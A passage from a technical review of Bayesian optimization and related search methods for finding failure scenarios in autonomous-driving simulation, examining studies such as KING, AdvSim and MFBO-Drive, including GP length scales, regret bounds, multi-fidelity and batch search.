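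In KING's results, Bayesian optimization was one route ahead of random search with 160 parameters, level with 320 and four routes behind with 640. This trend is expected if extra parameters hurt the surrogate, but a gap of four routes could easily be due to chance, so these results don't settle the matter either. A clearer test would keep KING's routes, score and number of queries, but change the controls only every two seconds, so that one actor needs 20 parameters instead of 160. If Bayesian optimization pulled ahead of uniform random search with 20 parameters but not with 160, the number of parameters would be the likely cause.

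### What happened when AdvSim moved more vehicles

Wang and colleagues varied the number of parameters by perturbing the trajectories of up to five vehicles at once in the scenes for P3. The collision rate was 32.0% with one vehicle, 33.5% with two, 30.6% with three, 28.4% with four and 26.9% with five. With half-second steps, the number of parameters would have grown from 28 to 140. They do not mention increasing the budget of 75 queries.

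More vehicles should make collisions easier to cause. A search that controls five vehicles can leave four close to their recorded paths and move the fifth as before, so the worst scenario available should be about as bad for the stack or worse. The decline must come from the limits on the allowed paths or from the search itself.

Wang and colleagues favor the first explanation because their limited sample of paths made plausible combinations harder to find when several vehicles moved. Hanselmann and colleagues similarly say that black-box methods succeed less often with four actors because the actors have to avoid each other as well as stay on the road.

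The surrogate may also have done worse as the number of parameters grew. With 140 parameters, AdvSim would have had about half a query per parameter, similar to KING. KING's results offer some support for this explanation. When the number of actors rose from two to four, SimBA succeeded on 8 fewer routes, CMA-ES on 10 fewer and Bayesian optimization on 4 fewer, while uniform random search succeeded on just as many. If the constraints were the only problem, random search should have succeeded on fewer routes too. But it did take twice as long to find collisions on half the routes, so the constraints probably made its task harder too.

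Alternatively, the search may have raised AdvSim's score by means other than collisions. Half of the score rewards plans that depart from the human driver's route, and the distance between the plan and that route grew from 6.63 with one moved vehicle to 7.86 with five. The stack's lateral acceleration also rose, from 3.18 to 4.62 m/s². Moving more vehicles may have forced the stack into larger detours that avoided a collision.

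Uniform random search over the same allowed paths would help separate these explanations. If its collision rate also fell as more vehicles moved, the surrogate would not be the main cause. AdvSim's records may already contain a small version of this test. If the first 20 queries of each search were random, as is usual, the number of collisions among them would show how well random search does with one to five vehicles.

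### Later comparisons

Later studies have not resolved the disagreement. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one behind AdvSim, repeated KING's protocol to test its own gradient-based method. It lists random search, Bayesian optimization and CMA-ES as baselines. Its single-actor figure for CMA-ES is 67.5%, identical to KING's, although it reports using a much newer GPU that should have completed more simulations in the same time. SAGA's own rate of 86.25% also matches the rate KING reported for its gradient method.

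These matches could be coincidences, since a rate based on 80 routes can take only 81 values, but they cast doubt on whether the baselines are new measurements. SAGA's introduction also gives black-box methods a success rate of 45%, which does not fit the 67.5%. Counting the study as independent confirmation of KING would be unwise.

*CaDRE* (2024) started from real recorded trajectories and compared its search with uniform random search, CMA-ES and several learning-based methods. CaDRE shifts its sampling towards promising areas while trying to keep the scenarios varied. In three types of scene, its average score was 24% to 37% higher than the best baselines' for the same number of samples. Guided search can therefore beat random sampling on realistic trajectories, but the comparison did not include Bayesian optimization.

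*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) takes it as established that methods searching for safety violations often scale poorly when several vehicles' whole trajectories can vary, and adds that they frequently depend on a few hand-crafted variables instead. This is a fair description of the studies in which Bayesian optimization did best, but it comes from a review of earlier work, not a new measurement.

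## Why do more trajectory parameters demand more simulations?

A GP predicts a scenario's score mainly from simulated scenarios close to it. Each added parameter gives scenarios another way to differ, so they lie further apart, and the same number of simulations leaves more of the search space without a useful prediction. How quickly this happens depends on how smooth the tester assumes the score to be. Since 2024, several groups have shown that assuming a smoother score lets Bayesian optimization work with hundreds or even thousands of parameters. But they typically used around 1,000 queries, compared with 75 in AdvSim and about 100 in KING, and none of them tested an autonomy stack.

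### How correlations disappear

Scale every parameter to run from 0 to 1 and draw two scenarios at random. The squared difference in a single parameter averages 1/6, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Standard Gaussian Process Can Be Excellent for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, derive. Over d parameters the squared distance averages d/6, so the two scenarios typically lie about √(d/6) apart. If every parameter has a length scale of 0.5, the squared exponential kernel gives scenarios at that distance a correlation of

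exp(−(d/6) / (2 × 0.5²)) = exp(−d/3)

| Parameters | Typical distance | Correlation with length scale 0.5 | Length scale that keeps the correlation at 0.51 | Typical score change from sweeping one parameter, with that length scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 1.83 | 0.001 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 2.16 | 0.0001 | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| 160 | 5.16 | 7 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4.47 | 0.22 |

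(The last column is in prior standard deviations of the score.)

When Awasthi and colleagues went from three parameters to six in their highway tests, the correlation between an average pair of scenarios at this length scale would have fallen from 0.37 to 0.14, which a GP can still use. At 20 parameters it is almost zero. Predictions depend on the nearest simulated scenarios rather than the average pair, but with 20 parameters even the nearest of 75 random queries typically has a correlation of about 0.05 with a new scenario, and all 75 together reduce the standard deviation of its predicted score by less than 1%. With two parameters, the nearest query would have a correlation above 0.99.

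In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) calculated how many evenly spread queries a GP needs before it differs visibly from a model that treats every scenario as unrelated to the rest. With the same length scale of 0.5, the GP needed about 3,000 queries for 18 parameters, and 5,000 were not enough for 24.

### Random sampling or local search

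If past queries provide no information about most new scenarios, the search may become random sampling, depending on the acquisition function and how well the software maximizes it.

Hvarfner and colleagues proved that expected improvement prefers to stay near the best scenario so far when the simulated scenarios are unrelated to each other. If f* is the best score, m the prior mean and v the prior variance, the next query's correlation ρ with the best scenario satisfies

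ρ √((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)) ≥ (f* − m) / √v

as long as f* is above m and the candidate correlates with no other simulated scenario. For a best score two standard deviations above the mean, ρ must be at least 0.75, which puts the next query within about 0.76 length scales of the best one.

UCB behaves similarly. With AdvSim's multiplier of 3, a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, a scenario far from all queries has a UCB of 3. If the best scenario so far scored 2, a scenario whose score has correlation ρ with it has a UCB of 2ρ + 3√(1 − ρ²). This peaks at 3.61 when ρ is 0.55, about 1.1 length scales from the best scenario, so an exact maximizer would pick its next query there.

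But the maximizer may never find that spot. With 28 parameters and a length scale of 0.5, a candidate drawn at random typically lies more than four length scales from the best scenario, and its UCB value is 3.0002. The surface around it is so flat that the gradient gives the maximizer almost no guidance. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi, 2025) demonstrated this effect for a refined form of expected improvement. In a 100-dimensional test with short length scales, the maximizer returned one of its random starting candidates, so the search became random sampling.

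The same search became local when the software also started from altered copies of the best scenarios. The usual method redraws each of the d parameters with probability 20/d, so about 20 change however many there are. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend this because a local search is a better fallback than a random one. That is probably right for a tester who has already found a near miss. But because the search is local, its success with hundreds of parameters doesn't prove that the GP has learned how the score behaves across the whole range.

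### Letting the length scale grow

Distances between points grow with √d, so the correlation stays constant if the length scale grows at the same rate. Hvarfner and colleagues build this scaling into the prior for the length scales. Fitting the model can still shorten the length scale of a parameter that turns out to matter.

Increasing the length scale with the number of parameters assumes that no single parameter matters much. When one parameter moves from one end of its range to the other, the correlation between the old and new scores is exp(−1/(2ℓ²)), where ℓ is the length scale. This move typically changes the score by 1.32 prior standard deviations with two parameters and ℓ = 0.5, but by only 0.22 with 160 parameters and ℓ = 4.47. Large differences in score must then come from many parameters changing together.

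Assuming a longer length scale may be reasonable for a driving score if each parameter is a quarter-second of steering, but it poorly describes a scene in which brief braking decides whether the vehicles collide. A longer length scale lets the GP extrapolate further from each simulation without adding information, and those predictions will be wrong if the score changes abruptly.

### What the regret bound promises

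The best-known guarantee for UCB comes from Srinivas and colleagues. The regret of a query is the difference between the best possible score and the score it returned. Let R_T be the total regret over T queries. For a finite set of candidate scenarios and a prior variance of at most 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_T ≤ √(C T β_T γ_T), with C = 8 / ln(1 + τ⁻²)

Here τ² is again the noise variance and β_T is the square of the UCB multiplier at query T. The remaining quantity, γ_T, is the maximum information gain, the most that any T queries could reveal about the score:

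γ_T = max ½ ln |I + τ⁻²K|

where K holds the kernel values between the T queries. For the squared exponential kernel, γ_T grows no faster than the order of (log T)^(d+1). Any power of log T eventually grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per query tends to zero. In the long run, the search approaches the worst scenario for the stack.

The bound on the average regret starts to shrink only when γ_T is well below T, and with many parameters this can take an impractical number of queries. Ignoring constants, (log T)^(d+1) stays below T only after about 93 queries for two parameters, two billion for six and more than 10⁶² for 28.

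For a tester with 75 queries and 28 parameters, the regret bound is too loose to be useful. The information gain can't exceed (T/2) ln(1 + τ⁻²), its value when queries are unrelated, and it nearly reaches that limit at a length scale of 0.5. Substituting this limit into the bound gives an average regret of at most 2√β_T. With 100 candidate scenarios and δ = 0.1, √β_T is about 5.7 after 75 queries, so the bound allows the average query to fall short of the best by up to 11.3 prior standard deviations. The best and worst of 100 independent scores would typically differ by only about five, so even picking scenarios at random would satisfy the bound.

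A search can succeed even when the upper bound on its regret is too loose to be useful, because the real regret can be far lower. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) contrasts theory in which regret grows exponentially with dimension with searches that make progress with thousands of inputs. The bound also assumes that the GP describes the score correctly, which would be false if the score jumps. Finally, the bound concerns the distance to the best available score, which may come from a near miss.

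### Fitting many length scales from little data

So far the length scales were known. In practice the tester has to estimate one for each parameter from the same few queries.

Suppose two queries differ by 0.5 in both braking and steering, and their scores are very different. Either parameter could be responsible. Shortening the length scale for braking and lengthening the one for steering can leave the scaled distance between the queries unchanged, so the original and adjusted length scales fit the data equally well. But they give different predictions for a new scenario in which only the braking changes.

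*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (Tang, Muthyala and Paulson, 2026) uses a counting argument to show why too few queries cannot determine every length scale. The data constrain the length scales only through the distances between pairs of queries, and n queries have n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If there are more parameters than pairs, some changes to the length scales have no effect on the fit. KING's 20 initial queries form 190 pairs, fewer than the 320 or 640 length scales its larger searches would need with one per parameter. AdvSim's 75 queries form 2,775 pairs, which is enough by this count, but the paper shows that the data can still constrain some combinations of length scales only weakly.

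One proposal is to use a single length scale for all inputs. Its predictions were tested on generated functions whose true length scales differed between inputs, which should favor fitting a separate length scale to each. Although the shared length scale was the wrong model for these functions, it could be estimated reliably, and it gave better predictions at every dimension and sample size reported.

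Software can also fail to fit the length scales. It usually adjusts them by following a gradient from a default starting value. If that value is too short, the correlations between queries are so close to zero that the gradient vanishes and the length scales never change. Xu and colleagues fitted GPs to 500 random points, starting from 0.693, the default in two widely used libraries. Fitting failed from 200 inputs upwards with the squared exponential kernel and at 600 with the Matérn kernel. (Their squared exponential kernel omits the factor ½, so 0.693 corresponds to 0.49 in the formula used here.) Starting from √d fixed the problem. KING's searches used 320 and 640 parameters, a range where a default start can fail, and this may have contributed to their poor results.

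### The limit of 20 inputs and its critics

Frazier's 2018 tutorial observes that most successful applications of Bayesian optimization had 20 inputs or fewer. It is the usual source for the stronger claim, which testers often hear, that GPs stop working above about 20 inputs. Papenmeier and colleagues describe the belief that grew from the tutorial as a limit of roughly 20 inputs for common budgets, unless special assumptions are made about the function. Xu and colleagues give the commonly believed limit as 15 or 20, and Doumont and colleagues cite evidence that naive versions of Bayesian optimization can lose to random search above 10.

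The table of correlations suggests why the rule held up. At a length scale of 0.5, the correlation between typical scenarios reaches 0.001 at about 20 parameters, and Hvarfner and colleagues note that the standard libraries favored short length scales. The rule is therefore partly a description of default settings, and recent studies have changed those settings:

| Study | Main change | Inputs | Result |
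|---|---|---|---|
| Hvarfner and colleagues | Prior length scales grow with √d | 12 to 6,392 in applied tasks | First or second on all five tasks with at least 124 inputs |
| Xu and colleagues | Matérn kernel, or longer starting length scales | 30 to 388 | At or near the top on eleven benchmarks |
| Papenmeier and colleagues | Starting length scale of √d/10, with some candidates near the best queries | 124 to 6,392 | Competitive with Hvarfner and colleagues' method |
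| Doumont and colleagues | Linear model after mapping the inputs onto a sphere | 60 to 6,392 | Matched the best methods |
| Tang and colleagues | One shared length scale | 100 to 6,392 in applied tasks | Often better than separate length scales |

These results show that 20 parameters is not a hard limit. They also complicate the explanation that KING simply had too few queries per parameter. On the task with 6,392 inputs, which control a simulated humanoid robot, well-configured searches made progress with 1,000 queries. That is 0.16 queries per input, about the same as in KING's largest search.

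Improving the score is easier than finding a failure, though. In the robot task, any increase in reward counts as progress. A tester who reduces the closest approach from 15 metres to 5 has improved the score a great deal but still hasn't found a collision.

Some of the benchmarks are also simpler than their size suggests. Papenmeier and colleagues found that only about 31 of the 124 inputs in a vehicle-design task, and about 69 of the 180 in a gene-data task, had much influence. The best solutions set most of the others to one end of their range, which a GP can learn from few queries. A search over another driver's movements has no obvious counterpart. Full braking throughout the scene would be easy to find, but it may not cause a collision.

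Doumont and colleagues found that a linear model matched the best GPs, even though it can't represent a function with several peaks. Its predictions were generally worse than an ordinary GP's on randomly placed test points, but about equally good on the points that a search went on to choose. This may be because the search stays within a small region where almost any function is nearly linear. Papenmeier and colleagues similarly attribute good performance at around 1,000 inputs to local search rather than an accurate surrogate. If so, these methods are good at making a known near miss worse, but less useful for finding the region where near misses occur.

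The query budget also matters. Doumont and colleagues used 1,000 queries for each task in the table, and Tang and colleagues used the same number for most methods. At a minute per simulation, one machine would need 284 days to search AdvSim's 409 scenes with 1,000 queries each. KING's simulator could run 1,000 queries in about 22 minutes, excluding model fitting, so repeating its comparison with a larger budget and the newer settings would take little compute.

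### What the specialized methods assume

Before these results, most researchers tackled large search spaces by assuming that the function had some simplifying structure.

Random embeddings assume that the score varies along only a few directions. The search chooses a short vector z, perhaps with 10 numbers, and a fixed random matrix A turns it into a full set of parameters, x = Az. Xu and colleagues note that Az often falls outside the allowed range. REMBO, an early version, clips it to the boundary, while later versions restrict the matrix or the search to avoid clipping.

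Sparse priors assume that most individual parameters are irrelevant. SAASBO keeps every parameter but gives the length scales a prior that makes nearly all parameters inactive unless the data show otherwise. It is slow because it averages over many plausible model settings instead of choosing one. Hvarfner and colleagues report that a single fit could take more than five minutes on four processors for a 388-input task, which is longer than many of the simulations it is meant to save.

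Trust regions require no such structure. TuRBO, the best-known version, searches only a box around the best scenario so far. *Memory-Guided Trust-Region Bayesian Optimization (MG-TuRBO) for High Dimensions* (2026) describes how the box doubles in size after a set number of consecutive improvements and halves after a set number of consecutive failures. If the box shrinks to its minimum size without improvement, the search restarts elsewhere. A small simulation budget allows few of these adjustments. If the tester allows one failure per parameter before halving the box, AdvSim's 28 parameters would require 28 consecutive failures per halving, so its 55 guided queries could halve the box at most once.

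Additive models write the score as a sum of functions that each depend on a small group of parameters:

f(x) = f₁(x¹) + f₂(x²) + … + f_M(x^M)

Each group of parameters is a low-dimensional problem that needs few queries. But the tester rarely knows the right groups, and a wrong grouping can trap the search at a local optimum. Xu and colleagues cite work in which randomly chosen groups did better than groups learned from the data.

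Hvarfner and colleagues argue that all of these methods work by assuming a simpler function, and that testers should choose one whose assumption they know holds. No method is best on every problem. Papenmeier and colleagues compared methods on three artificial functions with 100 inputs each and found that TuRBO did best on one, the scaled GP on another and CMA-ES on the third.

### Which assumption fits driving

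If the search sets a car's acceleration every half-second for six seconds, an extra 2 m/s² in the first half-second adds 1 m/s to the car's speed and carries it 5.75 metres further by the end. The same change in the second half-second carries it 5.25 metres further, and in the last half-second only 0.25 metres.

The assumption that only a few individual parameters matter therefore fits this problem poorly, because several early accelerations have nearly the same effect. SAASBO, which makes this assumption, could fit a model that uses one of them and leaves out neighboring ones that work almost as well.

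The effects also differ 23-fold between the first and last half-seconds, so a single shared length scale is crude. In Tang and colleagues' tests, separate length scales performed better only under the strongest variation, when the true values could differ by a factor of up to 199. Because the pattern follows from the car's motion, a tester could instead fix the ratios between the length scales in advance and estimate only their overall size. This would help less if the vehicles come closest in the middle of the scene, because the last accelerations would then not affect how close they get.

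A GP with a shared length scale also ignores how close in time two braking maneuvers are. Suppose the other car brakes for half a second, starting at 2.0 seconds. Braking at 2.5 seconds instead changes the car's final position by only half a metre, while braking at 5.5 seconds changes it by 3.5 metres. But as vectors of accelerations, both alternatives are equally far from the original, because each moves the braking from one entry to another. The GP therefore learns no more from simulating the original about braking at 2.5 seconds than about braking at 5.5.

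Describing the braking with two numbers, its start time and its strength, would remove this problem but also rule out behavior the tester hasn't thought of. A compromise is to let the search set the acceleration at a few times and interpolate between them. With points every two seconds, the 12 accelerations become four, but the search can no longer produce braking that lasts only half a second. Alternatively, the tester can keep all 12 and have the kernel compare the resulting paths instead of the accelerations. Braking at 2.0 and 2.5 seconds would then correctly count as similar.

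Driving thus comes closest to satisfying the assumption behind embeddings, that a few directions account for most of the variation in the score. But those directions are smooth changes over time, and random directions have less effect because their accelerations largely cancel. If each of the 12 accelerations is randomly +2 or −2 m/s², the car's speed typically changes by about 3.5 m/s, compared with 12 m/s for a steady 2 m/s².

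Additivity fails in many of the scenes that matter most. For example, a car ahead may brake at 2 seconds while a second car moves up in the next lane. Either movement alone may be harmless, because the ego vehicle can change lanes to avoid the first car and has no reason to change lanes if only the second car moves. When both happen, the second car blocks the lane change, and a model that adds separate effects for the two cars cannot predict the resulting collision.

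Sparsity makes more sense across actors than across moments, since most vehicles in a busy scene can't affect the ego vehicle within a few seconds. *Evaluation as Evolution* uses sparsity across actors in a search based on a generative traffic model instead of Bayesian optimization. It estimates the time to collision between every pair of road users, finds the small groups that repeatedly come into conflict, and perturbs only a few of their members. AdvSim applies a simpler version of the same idea by choosing the closest vehicle.

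### Tests on driving and other control problems

There seems to be no published test of random embeddings, SAASBO, TuRBO or high-dimensional additive models on an autonomy stack. The nearest evidence comes from simulated robots. Xu et al. and Doumont et al. both included a task in which 60 inputs set the positions of 30 waypoints for a rover crossing a two-dimensional map. Standard GPs with suitable settings and the linear model both did well on it. As in a trajectory perturbation, neighboring inputs shape neighboring parts of a path, but nothing on the map reacts to the rover.

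Tang and colleagues used a 100-input version of the rover task, where a shared length scale did somewhat better than separate ones. They also included two tasks whose inputs are a robot's actions at each step, apparently a walking robot with 300 inputs and a humanoid that must stand up with 1,003 inputs. The shared length scale reached a better median result on both, but the evidence was clear only for the humanoid. These tasks have the same form as setting another car's controls at every time step, except that the robot is the system under control, whereas a tester controls one vehicle to disturb the driving of another.

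*Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared some of the specialized methods on a working system outside robotics, tuning the settings that decide when a phone switches from one mobile-network cell to another. TuRBO performed better than SAASBO and a variable-selection method. This is weak evidence for driving, but it favors the method that does not depend on finding a few important parameters.

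## How can a fixed simulation budget be made to go further?

The searches that handled hundreds of parameters used about 1,000 queries, and few testers can run that many full simulations of every scene. They can instead simulate most scenarios in less detail, run several simulations at once, or do most of the searching on a fast copy of the planner. When Osikowicz and colleagues mixed less detailed and full simulations, their search found bad scenarios sooner than ordinary Bayesian optimization, but it was no better after the equivalent of 100 full simulations.

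### One model for cheap and expensive simulations

Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization adds the simulation's fidelity a (its level of detail) to the surrogate's inputs, so one model predicts the score f(x, a) of scenario x at any fidelity. The tester still wants to find the worst scenario at the highest fidelity, a*, but lower-fidelity runs, which take less compute, also provide information about it.

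With a GP, a simple way to do this is to multiply two kernels, one that compares scenarios and one that compares fidelities:

k((x, a), (x′, a′)) = k₁(x, x′) · k₂(a, a′)

A low-fidelity simulation is more useful the better it predicts the full-fidelity result. If a scenario's scores at the two fidelities have correlation ρ, and there is no noise, one low-fidelity run removes a fraction ρ² of the variance in the predicted full-fidelity score. With ρ = 0.9, that is 81%. If the low-fidelity run also takes a sixth of the compute, the tester can remove most of the uncertainty about six scenarios with the compute needed for one full simulation. With ρ = 0.3, each low-fidelity run removes only 9% of the variance, and the tester would do better to run the full simulation.

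A multi-fidelity search has to choose a fidelity as well as a scenario. MFBO-Drive, developed by Osikowicz and colleagues, first picks the scenario with the highest acquisition value at full fidelity. It then checks the fidelities in order of increasing computation and uses the first one whose predicted score is within a set tolerance of the full-fidelity prediction. Suppose the fidelity is the simulator's frame rate, and the surrogate predicts scores of 0.42, 0.50, 0.58 and 0.60 at 10, 20, 30 and 60 frames per second. With a tolerance of 0.05, MFBO-Drive runs the scenario at 30 frames per second, which takes half the computation of 60.

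This rule ignores the uncertainty of the predictions. If the surrogate has too little data to have learned how the frame rate affects the score, it will predict the same score at every level, and the rule will choose the level that needs the least compute. Osikowicz and colleagues saw a similar problem in preliminary tests, where the search relied too much on low-fidelity runs early on and settled on misleading scenarios. They therefore force a full-fidelity run with a 10% chance at each step.

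### How much MFBO-Drive saved

The stack under test was a small neural network that comes with the MetaDrive simulator and drives using simulated lidar and lane sensors. Each scenario has 461 parameters, which set the road layout, the ego vehicle's start and destination, and the starting positions, sizes and other attributes of up to 40 vehicles. They do not specify how those vehicles move over time. The study is therefore better evidence about how to use fewer simulations than about how to search over trajectory perturbations.

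The frame rate sets how often the simulator updates the world and applies the stack's commands. At 10 frames per second, a car going 20 m/s moves 2 metres between updates, and at 60 it moves 33 centimetres. The computation required is proportional to the frame rate, so Osikowicz and colleagues counted a run at 10 frames per second as one unit and a run at 60 as six.

They measured how well the stack drove with

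driving score = C × L × 0.65ˢ × 0.60ᵛ

where C is the share of the route completed, L is the share of time in the correct lane, s is the number of collisions with sidewalks and v is the number of collisions with vehicles. The search looks for the lowest value. A vehicle that completes its route in the correct lane but hits one car scores 0.60, while one that stops halfway without touching anything scores 0.50. The worst scenario by this measure need not involve a collision.

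Before comparing the searches, the researchers generated 100,000 scenarios and ran all of them at 60 frames per second. Each search could choose only from this pool, so the researchers knew the worst available scenario, x*. This let them calculate the simple regret, which is the gap between the worst scenario in the pool and the worst one found so far:

simple regret = | f(x_b, a*) − f(x*, a*) |

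where x_b is the search's best result after spending budget b. Unlike the total regret in the UCB guarantee, simple regret does not penalize a search for the harmless scenarios it tried along the way. This suits a tester who only wants the worst case.

Each search had a budget of 600 units, enough for 100 simulations at full fidelity, and the researchers repeated each search 50 times. They compared MFBO-Drive with uniform random search and with Bayesian optimization using the same random-forest surrogate. Both of these methods always ran simulations at 60 frames per second. The table shows the estimated probability that a search with MFBO-Drive had lower regret than a search with the other method, with ties counting as half.

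| Units spent | Equivalent full-fidelity runs | Against random search | Against single-fidelity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 70.3% | 67.7% |
| 200 | 33 | 69.7% | 59.7% |
| 300 | 50 | 71.5% | 53.3% |
| 400 | 67 | 66.5% | 48.9% |
| 500 | 83 | 65.6% | 47.9% |
| 600 | 100 | 69.3% | 47.5% |

MFBO-Drive was significantly better than random search throughout, but its lead over single-fidelity search was significant only at a budget of 100 units (p = 0.002) and had disappeared by 400. The reported improvements, 36.7% over random search and 16.8% over single-fidelity search, are in the area under the curve of regret against budget, which improves when bad scenarios are found early. A tester who can run only about 17 full simulations would benefit from the early lead, while one who can run 100 would end up with little advantage over single-fidelity search.

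Some of MFBO-Drive's early lead does not depend on its surrogate model. All the guided searches used their first 60 units of simulation budget on random scenarios. Single-fidelity search could run 10 scenarios in that budget, while MFBO-Drive could run about 20 because it also chose the frame rate at random and averaged three units per scenario.

The study also lacks a baseline in which random search uses 540 units to run 540 scenarios at 10 frames per second, then reruns the worst ten at 60 with the remaining 60 units. This would cover more than five times as many scenarios as the study's random search. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 36.7% comes from the surrogate and how much from running simulations at the lower frame rate.

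The surrogate appears to have helped, because single-fidelity search finished level with MFBO-Drive, which finished ahead of random search. If the two headline percentages are both reductions relative to the other method, single-fidelity search had an area about 24% smaller than random search at the same fidelity. Guided search did better here than in KING, although choosing from a pool of ready-made scenarios is a different task from setting another car's controls at every time step.

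Osikowicz and colleagues varied the share of forced full-fidelity runs from 0 to 50% and the initial random phase from 5% to 20% of the budget, and found no significant differences in final regret. The area measure was 22% worse when half the runs were forced to full fidelity and 8% better when none were, but without forced runs some searches became unstable.

### Was the random forest really a better surrogate?

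Osikowicz and colleagues chose the random forest after testing six models on 1,000 scenarios, each simulated at all four frame rates. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average score. The random forest reached 0.83, gradient boosting (another method based on decision trees) 0.60, and the best linear model 0.40. The GP scored −20.7, far worse than always predicting the average.

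Every model ran with the default settings of scikit-learn, a Python library. According to its *GaussianProcessRegressor* documentation, the defaults for a Gaussian process fix the length scale and the prior variance at 1 instead of fitting them to the data. The prior mean is zero unless the user chooses to normalize the scores, according to scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes* guide. The scikit-learn code also does not scale the inputs.

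The release notes for scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (April 2026) list fitting the default kernel's settings as a fix. The study by Osikowicz and colleagues was due to appear at a conference that June, so its experiments probably used an earlier version. The paper does not name the version or mention scaling the inputs beforehand.

With a length scale of 1 and positions in metres, moving a single vehicle by 5 metres reduces the correlation between two scenarios to 0.000004. Any new scenario is then unrelated to all the training data, and the GP predicts its prior mean, zero. The R² of a model that always predicts zero is

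R² = −(mean score / standard deviation)²

A model that had learned nothing and always guessed zero would get a value of −20.7 if the mean driving score were about 4.6 times the standard deviation, for example a mean of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Those figures are plausible for a stack that usually drives well, so the GP's result looks like that of such a model. Normalizing the scores would by itself have raised the value to about 0.

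Scaling every input to between 0 and 1 would not alone have made the GP useful. With 461 independent inputs, two random scenarios would still typically be about 8.8 length scales apart, with a correlation of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. A fair test would also use the longer starting length scales that recent studies recommend for many inputs.

The forest's 0.83 is probably too high, for a different reason. The researchers split the 4,000 results at random into ten parts and tested each part on a model trained on the other nine. For 99.9% of test rows, the training data would include the same scenario at another frame rate. Most scenarios score almost the same at every frame rate, so a model could do well by memorizing scores. A search needs predictions for scenarios it has never simulated, and keeping all four versions of each scenario in the same part would have tested how well the model makes them.

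The same copies would hardly have helped an unscaled GP. If the frame rate was entered as 10, 20, 30 or 60, even the closest two versions of a scenario were ten length scales apart. The test favored the forest in two ways, so it is not evidence that GPs are unsuitable for scenarios with 461 numbers.

### When the cheap simulation gives the wrong answer

Multi-fidelity search works only if low-fidelity simulations are informative about the dangerous scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues found that 92.5% of 1,000 random scenarios changed by less than 0.05 in driving score between neighboring frame rates. That is encouraging, but harmless scenarios are the least likely to change score, and the paper does not give a separate figure for dangerous ones. Small changes can also add up. A scenario whose score shifts by 0.04 in the same direction at each of the three steps from 10 to 60 frames per second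 changes by 0.12 in total.

A larger drop in fidelity can hide nearly all the failures. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired detailed simulators with much simpler ones that give the stack the true positions of other road users and simplify vehicle motion. The paired simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for one of the two stacks tested and 62.3% for the other, but both simulators in a pair showed a failure in only 1.7% of all scenarios.

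In one test, another car cut in front of the ego vehicle. A search using only the simple simulator ran 3,675 scenarios over six repeats and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. The same search in the detailed simulator ran 1,920 scenarios and found 772 failures. The extra scenarios in the first search didn't help because they tested for failures in the simple simulator rather than the detailed one.

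Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, whether a simple simulator and a detailed one would agree. Their genetic algorithm used the simple simulator only when the predicted probability of agreement was above 0.8. On average, it found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search that used only the detailed simulator.

For the second stack, a motion planner called FrenetiX, the detailed simulator alone found 16 failures per search, compared with 44 when a classifier chose the simulator. The paper attributes this gain to the classifier, but its control test suggests that most of it came from mixing the simulators. The classifier improved on random choice by 22%, so choosing a simulator at random would have found about 36 failures.

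The classifier also needs training data from both simulators. For an emergency-braking test, collecting this data took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as the three-hour search. Sorokin and colleagues divided the collection time over six searches, which raised the time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If they had counted it all toward a single search, the time per failure would have been about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds needed with the detailed simulator alone. The method saves time for a team that repeats its tests, provided the classifier stays accurate when the software changes.

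Even then, the simple simulator misses some failures. When the researchers reran a sample of its passing scenarios in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in the braking test and 16% in the FrenetiX test. A tester can remove false alarms by rerunning every apparent failure in the detailed simulator, but finding missed failures means rerunning the passes too, which uses up the simulation budget saved.

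### Running simulations in parallel

A tester with several machines can shorten the wait without reducing fidelity by running queries in parallel. At one minute each, AdvSim's 75 queries per scene would take 75 minutes on one machine. On 11 machines, the 20 initial queries would take two rounds and the 55 guided queries five, for a total of seven minutes. The initial queries can run together without loss because none depends on an earlier result. Guided queries are chosen with less information when run in parallel, because the search has to select all 11 in a round before any of their scores are available.

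When the search chooses a batch of scenarios, it needs a way to avoid choosing the same one repeatedly. GP-BUCB, a batch version of UCB, uses the fact that a GP's variance depends only on which scenarios are simulated, not on their results. After choosing the first scenario, GP-BUCB updates the variance as if that simulation had finished, leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and then chooses the next.

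In the hand-worked example with one parameter, the tester had simulated delays of 0 and 1 second, then used UCB with a multiplier of 3 to choose a next delay of about 1.83 seconds. Updating the variance there lowers the uncertainty nearby, so the second choice in the batch is about 0.54 seconds, between the two delays already simulated. The run at 1.83 seconds might then return a score of 2, far higher than any before. A tester who waited for this result before choosing again would try about 1.5 seconds, close to the dangerous delay just found, whereas a tester running the batch would have already used the second query at 0.54 seconds.

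Simulations can also be chosen in batches without a GP. In *Make Full Use of Testing Information*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a tree search to test driving systems. After each batch, the search divides the parameter space into better and worse regions, then samples the next batch from the most promising ones. They also train a neural network on images of the paths the vehicles drove, so each simulation contributes more than a single score.

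Many testers can use all their machines without batches. AdvSim searched 409 separate scenes, and a team with 100 machines could give each machine its own scene and run every search one query at a time. The whole set would take about as long as it would with batches, and every guided query would use all the earlier results for its scene. Batches are more useful when the team has only a few scenes to test or urgently needs the result for one.

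### Modeling the planner instead of the score

An ordinary surrogate has to learn both how the stack will respond and how bad the outcome will be. The second part is often known already. In an open-loop test, the score can be written as

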